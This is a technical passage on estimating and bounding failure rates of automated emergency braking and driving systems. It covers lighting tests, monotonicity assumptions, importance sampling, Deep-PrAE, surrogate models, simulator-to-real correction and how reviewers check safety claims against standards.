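More light helped both the Honda and the Mazda when the dummy wore black. When the dummy wore white, the Honda slowed less at 20 lux than at 10, and the Mazda did slightly worse with each increase in light. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, which make a pedestrian easier for human drivers to recognise. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in every trial but one.

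The lighting reversals are based on few trials. The journal version, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024), reports that the Subaru's one collision was 2% of its trials. The Subaru therefore had about 50 trials, or roughly four for each of the 13 combinations of clothing and light. If the other cars had as many, the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% could be partly chance. The result for reflective strips is more convincing because both cars failed to slow at every light level.

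The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) gives the outcome of every run in similar tests of four cars at 40 km/h, with five runs per car for each combination of clothing and light. With ordinary clothing, the cars avoided the dummy in 18 of 20 runs by day and 12 of 20 at night, so darkness was harder overall. High-visibility clothing had no consistent effect at night. The Honda Accord avoided the dummy in two of five runs with ordinary clothing and in none with high-visibility clothing, while the Chevrolet Malibu improved from one to three.

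The Tesla Model 3 braked automatically for the dummy in ordinary clothing in all five runs at night but in none by day. If day and night made no difference, the probability of all five runs with braking being at night would be 1 in 252, so the reversal in braking is hard to explain by chance. The difference in collisions, two by day and one at night, is much less clear. By day, the car warned the driver, who released the accelerator as the test required. The electric motor then slowed the car enough to avoid the dummy in three runs. A reversal in one part of the system may therefore have little effect on the outcome.

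### The physical argument

The best reason to expect monotonicity is that some conditions only remove information from the image. Fog, for example, hides details that an engineer cannot restore. If a detector works well in fog, the engineer could use it in clear air by first adding realistic fog to every image. The best possible detector for clear air is therefore at least as good as the best possible detector for fog.

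This argument does not prove that a given trained network performs better in clear air, because its performance also depends on its training images. In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026), a detector trained on very heavy fog found more objects in a heavily fogged example image than one trained on clear images. Training a detector mainly on foggy images could even make it perform better in fog than in clear air. Reflective strips may be a similar case, since they add information to the image but also make the pedestrian look unfamiliar.

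The argument also assumes that only the fog changes, which is false when a low sun shines on a clear evening. Vassilev and colleagues found that fog and low sun were among the conditions that most impaired the detectors they tested, so an assessor should not rank a clear evening as easy just because visibility is good.

Speed can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the car fails in 0.1% of slow encounters in clear air and 0.2% in fog, and in 1% of fast encounters in clear air and 2% in fog. Clear air is safer at either speed. But if half of the encounters in clear air are fast, compared with 10% in fog, the car fails in 0.55% of all clear encounters and 0.38% of all foggy ones. The assessor therefore has to include speed in the ranking or compare encounters at the same speed.

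### Testing for a trend

*Tests for ordered alternatives* check whether an outcome rises or falls across a ranked series of conditions. *Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data* (Vittorietti, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of this kind for measurements of metals. They compare how well the data fit a constant average and an average that never falls from one level to the next, which isotonic regression estimates. The tester rejects the constant average if the isotonic fit is better by more than chance would plausibly explain.

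Such a result shows a trend, but it doesn't rule out a reversal between two levels. In the earlier isotonic regression example, the car had 1, 6, 3, 3 and 12 failures per 100 encounters, from clear air to dense fog. In a pass-or-fail version of the test, if the failure rates were equal, a trend this strong would appear only about once in 1,000 repetitions. But the result would be the same with 1, 4, 4, 4 and 12 failures, because isotonic regression averages the three middle counts. The test therefore gives no information about whether haze is more dangerous than light mist.

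A tester can compare those two levels directly, but six failures in haze and three in mist are too few to establish a reversal or rule one out. If haze and mist were equally dangerous, haze would still have at least six of the nine failures about a quarter of the time.

### What a spot check can find

The remaining option is to run some tests in conditions ranked as easy and see whether the car does worse than expected. Small samples rarely reveal a reversal, where the car fails more often in the easier condition. Suppose the car fails in 1% of encounters in dense fog and 2% in clear air, and the tester runs 100 encounters in each. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two failure rates, would detect the reversal at the 5% level only about 2% of the time. The tester would need roughly 1,800 encounters in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. If both failure probabilities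 were a hundred times lower, the number needed would rise to about 185,000.

A simpler approach is to look for any failures in the easy condition. The table shows how often 100 encounters would include no failures.

| True failure probability in the easy condition | Chance of no failure in 100 encounters |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

Spot checks are therefore good at finding gross errors, such as a car that never brakes for reflective strips, but much less useful for supporting a low bound. Suppose the assessor has a 0.1% bound on the failure rate from tests in fog and wants a 95% chance of noticing if the rate in clear air exceeds it. By the zero-failure rule, this takes about 2,995 encounters in clear air. If the car passes them all, these tests establish the 0.1% bound for clear air directly, so the assessor no longer needs the monotonicity assumption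 there.

Measurements that vary in every encounter provide more information than counts of rare failures. Suppose the car first detects an obstacle at an average of 60 metres in fog but 50 metres under a low sun, with a standard deviation of 10 metres in each condition. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, about 13 encounters in each condition would give an 80% chance of finding the difference. This comparison covers only perception, so the assessor must still work out whether the shorter distance makes a collision more likely. The tester can also record how close the car came to the obstacle, as AAA did, which reflects braking as well as detection.

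### An allowance for violations

An assessor who cannot rule out a reversal may still be able to limit its size and add that limit to the bound, as in Dimitriadis and colleagues' correction. If p(h) and p(e) are the failure probabilities in the harder and the easier condition, U is the upper bound from tests in the harder one, and δ is the limit, then

p(e) ≤ p(h) + δ ≤ U + δ.

The same allowance works when the assessor pools tests from several harder conditions. Each of those conditions has a failure probability of at least p(e) − δ, so the pooled bound is valid for p(e) − δ. Adding δ gives a valid bound for p(e).

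To claim a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ in both dense fog and clear air, the assessor needs the fog tests to give an upper bound of at most 10⁻⁴ − δ.

| Allowance δ, per 100,000 | Bound needed in fog, per 100,000 | Failure-free encounters needed in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 9 | 33,300 |
| 5 | 5 | 59,900 |
| 9 | 1 | 299,600 |

The allowance has to be well below the target of 10 in 100,000. An allowance of 1 in 100,000 adds about a tenth to the number of tests, 9 in 100,000 multiplies it by ten, and at 10 in 100,000 no amount of fog testing can support the claim for clear air. In the small braking model, trimming caused an error of 0.4 percentage points, or 400 in 100,000, which is 40 times the target.

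The assessor also has to apply δ to the right pair of conditions. Suppose there are five visibility levels, from clear air to dense fog. If performance at each level can be up to δ worse than at the next harder level, performance in clear air can be up to 4δ worse than in dense fog.

For rare failures, a limit on the ratio between the two failure probabilities may be easier to defend than a limit on their difference. If failure is at most 1.5 times as likely in clear air as in dense fog, the assessor multiplies the fog bound by 1.5. A 10⁻⁴ claim then takes about 45,000 failure-free encounters in fog. Justifying either kind of limit by testing alone takes a large number of encounters. For example, showing that the failure probability is higher in clear air by less than 1 in 100,000 takes more encounters than testing clear air directly against the 10⁻⁴ target. Most of the support therefore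 has to come from knowledge of how the car works.

### Using the assumption in practice

These results suggest a procedure for an assessor who wants to use monotonicity:

1. **State the ordering precisely.** The assessor names the failure, the condition that varies and the conditions that stay the same. "Fog is harder than clear air at the same speed, in the same light and for the same obstacle" is easier to defend than "fog is harder".

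2. **Rank conditions only within one control mode.** A control mode is a range of situations in which the controller follows the same rule, such as light braking. If the car limits its speed in dense fog, its results there may not apply to faster driving in clear air. The assessor also has to look ahead, because both cars in the speed example started under light braking and only the faster one reached the strong-braking zone after a second. If two approaches can enter different modes, the assessor leaves them unranked, which means more tests or less trimming.

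3. **Test on both sides of each boundary.** In the earlier braking example, the controller started light braking at 65 metres and full braking at 50. The tester should therefore include obstacles that first become visible just inside and just outside these distances. The same applies where the detector changes abruptly, for example where the car switches between low and high beams.

4. **Run spot checks in the easy conditions.** These should include unusual but realistic cases, such as low sun and reflective clothing. The tester records detection distances and stopping distances as well as collisions.

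5. **Choose the allowance before seeing the results.** The assessor explains why δ cannot be larger and repeats the check after every retraining.

6. **Report the bound with and without the assumption.** Suppose the car completes 299 encounters in dense fog and 60 in clear air without a failure. The 95% upper bound for clear air is 0.8% with the assumption and an allowance of zero, because all 359 encounters count. Without the assumption, only the 60 clear encounters count, and the bound is 4.9%.

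## Choosing simulated tests when failures are rare

A simulator can run encounters that would be too slow or too dangerous to test on a road, but if the car rarely fails, random simulation needs many runs to find failures. Testers can reduce the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the difference. This works well only if the tests cover every important way the car can fail. The estimate also applies to the simulated car, which may behave differently from the real one.

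### The cost of random simulation

Suppose the failure probability is p and the tester simulates N random encounters. The number of failures averages Np and typically varies by about √(Np), so the relative error of the estimated failure probability is about

1 / √(Np).

Estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means about 10^(q + 2) runs if p is 10^(−q). For a failure probability of one in a million, this is 100 million runs, or about three years at one run per second. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, note that an error of 1% would take 10 billion runs. Under the zero-failure rule, 3 million runs are enough for a bound of one in a million, but the car has to pass all of them.

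Many simulation tools are designed to find failures rather than estimate their probability. Foresee, described in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), looks for near misses in simulated drives and changes the situation slightly at those points, which turns many of the near misses into failures. This helps developers find and fix faults, but the number of failures the tool finds depends on how extensively it searches, so that number does not give a failure probability.

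### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws tests more often from dangerous conditions and gives each failure a weight that corrects for this. Let u(x) be the share of actual use in condition x, t(x) the share of tests in that condition, and f(x) the failure probability there. The overall failure probability is

Σ u(x) · f(x) = Σ t(x) · [u(x) / t(x)] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the tests, with each failure counted as u(x)/t(x) instead of 1. This ratio is the *weight*, and the distribution t is the *proposal*. The equation holds if the proposal can produce every condition in which the car can fail.

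Suppose dense fog accounts for 1% of encounters. The car fails in 1 in 100 encounters in fog and 1 in 1,000,000 in clear air, so its overall failure probability is 1.01 in 10,000. The tester simulates 10,000 encounters, half of them in fog.

| | Dense fog | Clear air |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actual use | 1% | 99% |
| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected failures in 5,000 tests | 50 | 0.005 |
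| Expected failures after weighting | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The weighted failures add up to 1.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct probability. An estimate with a 10% error takes about 39,000 runs with this proposal, compared with 990,000 random runs.

Running even more tests in fog would make the estimate worse. With 90% of tests in fog, a failure in clear air would have a weight of 9.9, and the tester would need about 107,000 runs. Importance sampling saves few runs if the failures are spread across common conditions. In the earlier example of dry weather and heavy rain, about half of the failures happen in dry weather, so testing equally in both conditions reduces the variance by only about 2%.

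### Missing a failure region

A proposal distribution that concentrates on one kind of failure can hide another. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* for a normally distributed quantity that causes failures when it is very low or very high.

Suppose the quantity is brightness, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The car fails in glare above 4 and in darkness below −3.6. These conditions have probabilities of 3.2 and 15.9 in 100,000, or 19.1 in total. A tester who knows only about the glare draws brightness values from a bell curve centred on 4. After 10,000 runs, the weighted estimate is about 3.2 in 100,000, with an apparent standard error of about 2%, but the true value is six times as high.

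The formula is still correct on average because the proposal includes darkness. But the chance of drawing a dark enough encounter is about 1.5 in 100 trillion, and a failure there would have a weight of more than 5 billion. Almost every practical series of tests would therefore miss such failures and give an estimate that is too low, with a small apparent error.

In this example, 10,000 ordinary random runs would have about an 80% chance of including a failure in the dark. A tester can guard against the problem by drawing some of the tests from the operational profile. If a tenth are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10, but the series would have only about a 15% chance of including a failure in the dark.

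### Sampling the detector's mistakes

When a system relies on a learned detector, the dangerous event is often several misses in a row, so Innes and Ramamoorthy apply importance sampling to the detector's errors. They also avoid simulated images, which look different enough from real ones that a detector may make different mistakes on them.

They first recorded how a YOLOv3 detector performed on KITTI, a collection of real traffic images. They then trained a small neural network on 37,498 labelled obstacles to predict the chance that the detector would detect an obstacle, given 14 numbers describing its type, position, rotation and how much of it is hidden. This *perception error model* replaces the camera and detector in the simulator.

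A second network, the proposal, makes misses more likely at certain distances. Innes and Ramamoorthy train it in stages:

1. Simulate 100 approaches with the current proposal.
2. Rank them by how close they came to a crash.
3. Adjust the proposal to make the most dangerous approaches more likely, favouring those that are more probable under the error model.
4. After ten stages, simulate 100 new approaches and weight the crashes.

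This is a form of the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly refits a proposal to the most dangerous runs so far. The weight of a crash is the product of one ratio per time step. Each ratio is the probability of that step's detection or miss under the error model divided by its probability under the proposal. The weights can differ so much that a few runs dominate the training, so Innes and Ramamoorthy raise them to the power 0.1 in the third step. The final estimate uses the full weights.

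In their experiment in the CARLA simulator, a car follows 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h until the car in front stops abruptly. The controller applies the emergency brakes if it receives a detection within 10 metres, and a gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash. The table shows averages over ten repetitions.

| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
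| Fixed 50% detection rate | 77 of 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Fixed 50% detection rate | 748 of 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive proposal | 52 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed proposal produces the most crashes but the worst estimate, because it also adds misses where they do not matter. If the real detection rate is 99%, each unnecessary miss lowers the weight of a crash by a factor of 99. The adaptive proposal leaves the detection rate almost unchanged at safe distances and lowers it only as the car gets dangerously close.

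The experiment cannot support Innes and Ramamoorthy's description of their estimates as accurate, because nobody knows the true value. The standard error of the adaptive estimate is about three quarters of the estimate. Two other ways of ranking the approaches gave 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is reasonable agreement for such a small number, although methods that miss the same failures can also agree with each other.

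The error model is a bigger concern than the sampling. It draws each detection separately, so a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely unless one of the 14 numbers explains both. As the earlier example with easy and hard obstacles showed, this can make long runs of misses look far too rare. The 14 numbers also leave out weather and time of day, and they predict misses only moderately well. The model scored 0.78 on a standard scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ therefore applies to the error model and is probably far too low for a real car. The sampling method would also work with an error model that used recent detections and misses.

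### An upper bound from a monotone failure set

Arief and colleagues designed Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, or Deep-PrAE, to avoid underestimating the probability of failure without detecting the error. Like the methods of de Rocquigny and Bousquet, it applies when the conditions fully determine the outcome, and it assumes that a car that fails in one condition also fails in every harder one. They call such a set of failing conditions *orthogonally monotone*. Deep-PrAE adds an efficient way to calculate the probability of the conditions that safe runs have not ruled out as failures.

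Suppose fog density and road slipperiness vary independently, each on a bell-curve scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The car stops safely at (3, 3.5) and at (3.5, 3). Failures are then possible only if one condition exceeds 3.5 or both exceed 3. This region is an *outer approximation* of the failure set, because it contains every failure and may also contain safe conditions. Its probability is 4.7 in 10,000, so the failure probability is at most that.

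With many conditions, nobody can calculate this probability by hand. Importance sampling can estimate it, but needs a proposal that covers the whole region. Deep-PrAE builds this proposal from the region's *dominating points*, each the most likely point in its part of the region. In this example, they are (3.5, 0), (0, 3.5) and (3, 3). A proposal centred only on (3.5, 0) would usually produce an estimate of about half the true value.

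The full method has five steps:

1. Run the simulator on a first set of conditions, chosen by any search method that produces both crashes and safe runs.
2. Clear everything easier than each safe run.
3. Train a neural network to separate crashes from safe runs, then adjust its threshold until every point that it classifies as safe lies in the cleared region.
4. Find the most likely point that the network classifies as a failure, set aside the part of the region beyond it, and repeat until nothing remains.
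5. Draw samples from bell curves centred on these points, and calculate the weighted share that the network classifies as failures.

The third step makes the bound slightly looser but gives the region a smoother boundary. Without it, each safe run adds corners, and each corner can become another dominating point. The last step takes little compute because it does not use the simulator. If the failure set is monotone, a poor network makes the bound looser, but the expected result is still at least the true failure probability, however poor the network is.

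### Experiments with Deep-PrAE

The first test was an artificial problem with two conditions and, in one version, a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of the two dominating points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its apparent error was mostly below 5%. Deep-PrAE started from the same misleading samples but gave a valid upper bound on the failure probability. Without the neural network, the bound was up to a hundred times looser.

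*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to other distributions without heavy tails and adds two test problems. In one, failures lie outside a five-dimensional ball, so there are infinitely many equally likely dominating points. The cross-entropy method underestimated the failure probability even with 75 bell curves, while Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds. The other problem is a ten-step random walk, where Deep-PrAE's bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability. The sampling error was below 5% after 30,000 samples, compared with 15% after a million random runs.

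In the most realistic experiment, a car follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The driver changes acceleration at random every four seconds, which gives 15 random inputs. Random simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. In the version with the weakest brakes, Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 without the neural network. Arief and colleagues calculate that checking whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, instead of 3.7 months of random simulation. The error of about 1% they give for these runs is the sampling error of the bound and does not measure how far the bound is from the true crash probability.

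The guarantee does not strictly apply to this experiment, because Arief and colleagues describe the driving problem only as close to monotone. As evidence, the longer paper plots crashes against pairs of the first five accelerations, with the others held constant. These plots look monotone, but they cover a small part of a 15-dimensional space. There may also be exceptions, such as when the driver in front brakes early and both cars slow down, which could prevent a crash when that driver brakes again later. The true crash probability is unknown, so the experiment cannot show whether the upper bound was valid.

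The following car also receives exact distances and speeds, so the experiment does not test perception. A tester could include a detector by treating the random number that determines each detection as another condition. Monotonicity would then require that an extra missed detection never makes the car safer, which is plausible for a stationary obstacle if braking early does no harm. But a five-second approach with 20 images per second would add 100 conditions.

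A later method from the same group gives an estimate instead of an upper bound. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) report in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that it needed 43 times fewer samples than random simulation to reach a relative error of 10%. The estimate was much less conservative than the bound, but a safety claim usually requires the bound.

### Surrogate models

A detailed simulation can be so slow that even a few thousand runs take too long. A *surrogate model* is a fast approximation of the simulator, such as a neural network fitted to a few hundred runs. The tester can quickly evaluate it in millions of conditions. In a 2024 review, Bousquet explains that most guarantees for surrogates describe what happens as the number of simulator runs grows without limit. They do not show that an estimate based on a few hundred runs is conservative.

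A tester can make a surrogate more cautious by shifting its predictions. Suppose the surrogate predicts how far from the obstacle the car stops. The tester compares its predictions with 299 new random simulator runs, finds that the largest overestimate is 0.8 metres, and subtracts 0.8 metres from every prediction. The calculation behind the zero-failure rule then shows, with 95% confidence, that the shifted surrogate overestimates this distance in at most 1% of encounters, so the failure probability is at most the shifted surrogate's failure probability plus 1 percentage point.

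The extra 1% removes most of the benefit, because 299 simulator runs without a failure would give a 1% bound without a surrogate. Bousquet uses a looser inequality, which needs about 8,280 runs to reach 1%, and then concludes that the surrogate's failure probability is itself an upper bound. This does not follow, because the 1% of encounters in which the surrogate is too optimistic could include all the failures.

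Bousquet's experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. With two varying conditions and a true failure probability of 10%, the supposed upper bound was too low in 8% of repetitions. With four conditions and a true probability of 0.1%, it was too low in 34%, even though the average bound was about six times the true value.

Stronger bounds need an assumption about how the simulator behaves between tests, such as monotonicity or a limit on how quickly the result can change. Suppose the car has to stop at least 5 metres from the obstacle, and it stops 8 metres away when visibility is 50 metres. If that gap changes by at most 0.1 metres for each metre of visibility, the car also meets the requirement at any visibility from 20 to 80 metres. In an example with one varying condition and a known limit on the rate of change, 32 runs were enough to give an upper bound of 0.25% on a failure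 probability of 0.21%.

This method also needs many more runs as conditions are added. At the best possible general rate, halving the gap between the upper and lower bounds takes about twice as many runs with two conditions and eight times as many with four. The limit on change is also hard to justify for a car with a camera, because one additional miss can delay braking by a whole image and make the stopping point jump. Engineers can calculate such a limit for a neural-network surrogate, but it applies only to the surrogate, not the simulator. Bousquet expects that monotonicity and limited change will usually hold only for some conditions, with the others fixed.

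### Correcting the simulator with real tests

All of these methods estimate how often the car fails in a simulator. To find out how often it fails in reality, a tester can repeat some of the simulated encounters with a real car and correct the estimate by the average difference:

corrected estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result).

The first average is the simulated failure rate over all simulated encounters. The second is the average difference between real and simulated results, and it uses only the encounters run both ways. Suppose the car fails in 2% of 100,000 simulated encounters. The tester repeats 500 randomly chosen ones on a test track, where the real car fails 15 times. The simulated car failed in 9 of those 500. The correction is (15 − 9)/500, or 1.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.2%.

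How much the simulator helps depends on whether the same encounters fail in simulation and on the track. If all 9 encounters that fail in simulation are among the 15 that fail on the track, the 500 pairs are about as informative as 1,200 track tests without a simulator. If none of them are, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the track results alone, even though the overall failure rates are the same in both cases.

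Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, reduce this risk by multiplying the simulated results by a factor that is close to zero when they agree poorly with the real ones. With n pairs, k additional simulations and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results, the variance falls to

1 − ρ² · k / (k + n)

times its value without the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use the simpler correction to test a robot arm that picks up and places objects. They calculate confidence intervals that are valid even for small samples.

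| Real system and measurement | Correlation | Benefit from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to the nearest vehicle | Above 0.9 | 138 pairs as informative as 807 real tests |
| Robot arm, first control program | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, second control program | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, second control program, easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |
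| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

The car result comes from a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, which makes close agreement easier to achieve. Badithela and colleagues also found that intervals based on estimated correlations, like those of Luo and colleagues, can contain the true average less often than they should as the number of simulations grows. Badithela and colleagues' own intervals stop shrinking at a width set by the uncertainty in the differences between real and simulated results, and only more real tests can narrow them further.

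### Rare failures outside the simulator

The table does not include any measurements of rare failures. The real car's failure probability is at most the simulated failure probability plus the share of encounters in which the real car fails and the simulated one does not. If the tester runs 500 random encounters both on the track and in simulation and never sees such a mismatch, the 95% upper bound on that share is 0.6%. Even if the simulated car almost never fails, the bound for the real car is about 0.6%, the same as from 500 failure-free track tests alone. A tighter bound requires as many real encounters as it would without a simulator, unless the assessor can justify a limit on the mismatch in some other way.

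Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may miss rare dangerous cases. It also requires pairs that represent actual use, but developers often collect data mainly from unusual or dangerous drives.

Running real tests only where the simulator predicts danger would miss scenarios that are safe in simulation but fail on the real system. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) therefore describes a method that also runs real tests where the predicted risk is low. For the braking car, these tests could use the same unusual cases as the spot checks for monotonicity.

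The correction can also become invalid when the car or simulator changes. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, a simulator's agreement with real results applies only to the control programs and measurements that the testers compared. For example, the learned simulator Ctrl-World correctly predicted how well robots followed instructions but underestimated how often they completed the task, because it modelled contact and motion poorly. A tester who retrains the braking car's detector therefore needs new pairs, even if the simulator is unchanged.

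## Reviewing the finished safety claim

The reviewer who accepts or rejects an assessment has usually not run any of the tests. To check the result, the reviewer needs the definition of a failure, the test unit, the operational profile, the confidence level and a list of the assumptions. The reviewer also needs the bound recalculated with each assumption removed in turn, to show how much of the claim comes from tests and how much from judgement.

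Each part has to be precise enough for someone else to repeat the calculation. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives the example of a requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road". Nobody can test this until it states how far away the detector must find the pedestrian, how much of the pedestrian may be hidden, and how many errors in a row the car can tolerate. The reviewer should also see the dated test plan and the log of every run, including discarded runs. Discarding a single collision from 3,000 encounters lowers the 95% upper bound on the collision rate from 0.16% to 0.10%.

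### A claim of "below 0.1% per encounter"

Suppose the manufacturer of the braking car claims, with 95% confidence, that the car fails in fewer than 0.1% of encounters with a stationary obstacle, both in fog and in clear air. The tester ran 3,000 encounters in fog and 200 in clear air, with no failures. The arithmetic is correct, because 3,000 failure-free encounters give a bound of just under 0.1% in fog, and the monotonicity assumption extends that bound to clear air. The table shows what the reviewer finds on checking each line and the bound that results from correcting only that line.

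| Part of the claim | What the assessment states | What the reviewer finds | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | No collisions | The car had to stop more than 5 metres away, and in six foggy runs it stopped closer | 0.39% in fog |
| Test unit | 3,000 encounters in fog | Ten runs in each of 300 set-ups | 1.0% in fog |
| Operational profile | All driving in fog | No tests at night, when 0.5% of foggy encounters occur | 0.6% in fog |
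| Confidence level | 95% | The team tested five versions of the detector and reported the best | 0.15% in fog |
| Monotonicity | The fog tests also count for clear air | Only 200 tests took place in clear air | 1.5% in clear air |

The monotonicity assumption and the repeated runs change the bound most. Counting each set-up once gives a bound of 1.0%, which holds however strongly the ten runs are correlated. If the correlation were only 0.1, the bound would be about 0.19%, but the correlation cannot be estimated from a series without collisions.

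The missing night tests add 0.5 percentage points, because the reviewer has to allow for the car failing in every foggy encounter at night. More daytime tests cannot reduce this. Choosing the best of five versions has the smallest effect, because dividing the 5% error allowance among them raises the bound by about half.

The defects also add up. If the six close stops happened in four of the 300 set-ups, correcting the first four lines together gives a bound of about 4.3% in fog, 43 times the claimed figure. The same tests still support a weaker claim, with a bound of about 1.5%, if the manufacturer excludes night driving in fog and limits the claim to collisions.

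### From a bound to a safety argument

A *safety argument* explains why a system is acceptably safe and links each claim to its evidence. Burton starts from a contract: whenever the input meets certain assumptions A, the output must meet certain guarantees G. Nobody can prove this for every image that a camera might record, so the developer aims for a probability instead:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC.

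Here AC is the *acceptance criterion*, which is 99.9% for a failure limit of 0.1%. The probability depends on how often each input occurs in use, and Burton notes that nobody can describe these frequencies perfectly for driving.

Burton therefore replaces the true failure probability with the measured failure rate. A reviewer should use the upper confidence bound instead. Two failures in 3,000 encounters give a measured rate of 0.07%, which appears to meet the 0.1% limit, but the 95% upper bound is 0.21%. Burton does add that a lower target requires a more precise estimate.

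Even a correct bound is only one part of the argument, because it depends on assumptions that need their own evidence. Burton distinguishes four categories of evidence:

- direct measurements of the failure rate;
- tests of specific weaknesses in the model, such as long runs of misses or sensitivity to small changes in the image;
- measures that catch errors during operation, such as a plausibility check or a second sensor;
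- measures taken during design, such as better training data or a narrower operational design domain.

Burton argues that evidence from one category will usually not be convincing by itself, and that the developer should make the remaining "leap of faith" as small as possible.

The categories can combine, for example when a car has a second sensor. Suppose the camera misses the obstacle in 1% of encounters and a radar catches 90% of those misses, so the car misses the obstacle in 0.1% of encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the radar catches at least 90% of the camera's misses, the tester needs 29 camera misses, and the radar must catch all of them. Collecting 29 misses in ordinary driving would take about 2,900 encounters, almost as many as it would take to test the whole car directly against the 0.1% limit. The tester saves effort only by producing camera misses on purpose, and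 then has to show that they resemble the misses that occur in use.

### What the standards require

Three widely used standards leave the required failure rate to the developer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part is broken, such as poor detection in fog. According to Burton, it requires quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal and *validation targets*, measurable results that developers use to argue that they have met the criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and requires a safety argument that also covers the training and test data. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety argument for the whole autonomous product. It also requires developers to track indicators of whether the argument still holds after release. A safety claim should name the edition it follows,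 because these standards change.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves in defined conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary for European companies, the system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver and must not pose an unreasonable risk to other road users. Inspectors review the manufacturer's safety processes and safety file, and an independent laboratory then tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road.

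The Chinese industry ministry's announcement, published in *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (法治网, 2026), names separate national standards for these three kinds of test but mentions no required mileage, number of tests or confidence level. In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (唐, 2026), Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, says the test scenarios include electric bicycles to reflect Chinese traffic.

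Running a list of scenarios can reveal gross faults, but passing them does not establish a low failure rate. If a laboratory ran one scenario three times without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 63%. The statistical evidence therefore has to come mainly from the manufacturer's own tests, which the safety file can document.

More detailed guidance may follow. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists six draft technical documents on AI in vehicles that are open for comment until 10 December 2026, including two on testing AI-based driving systems. The documents would not be binding.

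### When a bound stops applying

A bound applies to one version of the car and one operational profile. A change to either can invalidate it, but some of the old evidence may still be useful.

| Change | Evidence that can remain valid | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of known conditions | Bounds for each condition | The new mix |
| New city | Results for conditions that also occur there | How often new conditions occur, and tests in them |
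| New camera | Measurements of the brakes and of how often the car meets obstacles | Detector tests and complete encounters |
| Retrained detector | The same measurements, and recordings that the team did not use for retraining | Results for the new detector, and a new check of monotonicity |

When a car moves to a new city, a few tests on unfamiliar obstacles can reverse most of the resulting increase in its failure bound. Suppose the car had a valid upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate per encounter, but 2% of encounters in the new city involve a kind of obstacle that the tests did not include. Before these obstacles are tested, the bound is 2.1%. After 59 failure-free encounters with them, the 95% upper bound for these obstacles is 5%, and the overall bound falls to about 0.2%, with a combined confidence of at least 90%.

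After retraining, the tester can replay old recordings through the new detector. If the new detector makes the car brake at the same moment and equally hard, the car would have moved in the same way and the camera would have recorded the same images, so the old result also holds for the new detector. If the braking differs, the recorded images from that point on no longer match what the camera would have seen.

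Suppose the tester replays 3,000 independent, failure-free encounters and the braking differs in 40. Counting all 40 as failures gives a bound of 1.7%. The tester can remove an encounter from this count by showing that the car would still have stopped in time, for example because it would have braked earlier. Driving the encounter again does not fully replace this check, because the images would differ slightly and the detector could succeed on them even if it failed on the original ones.

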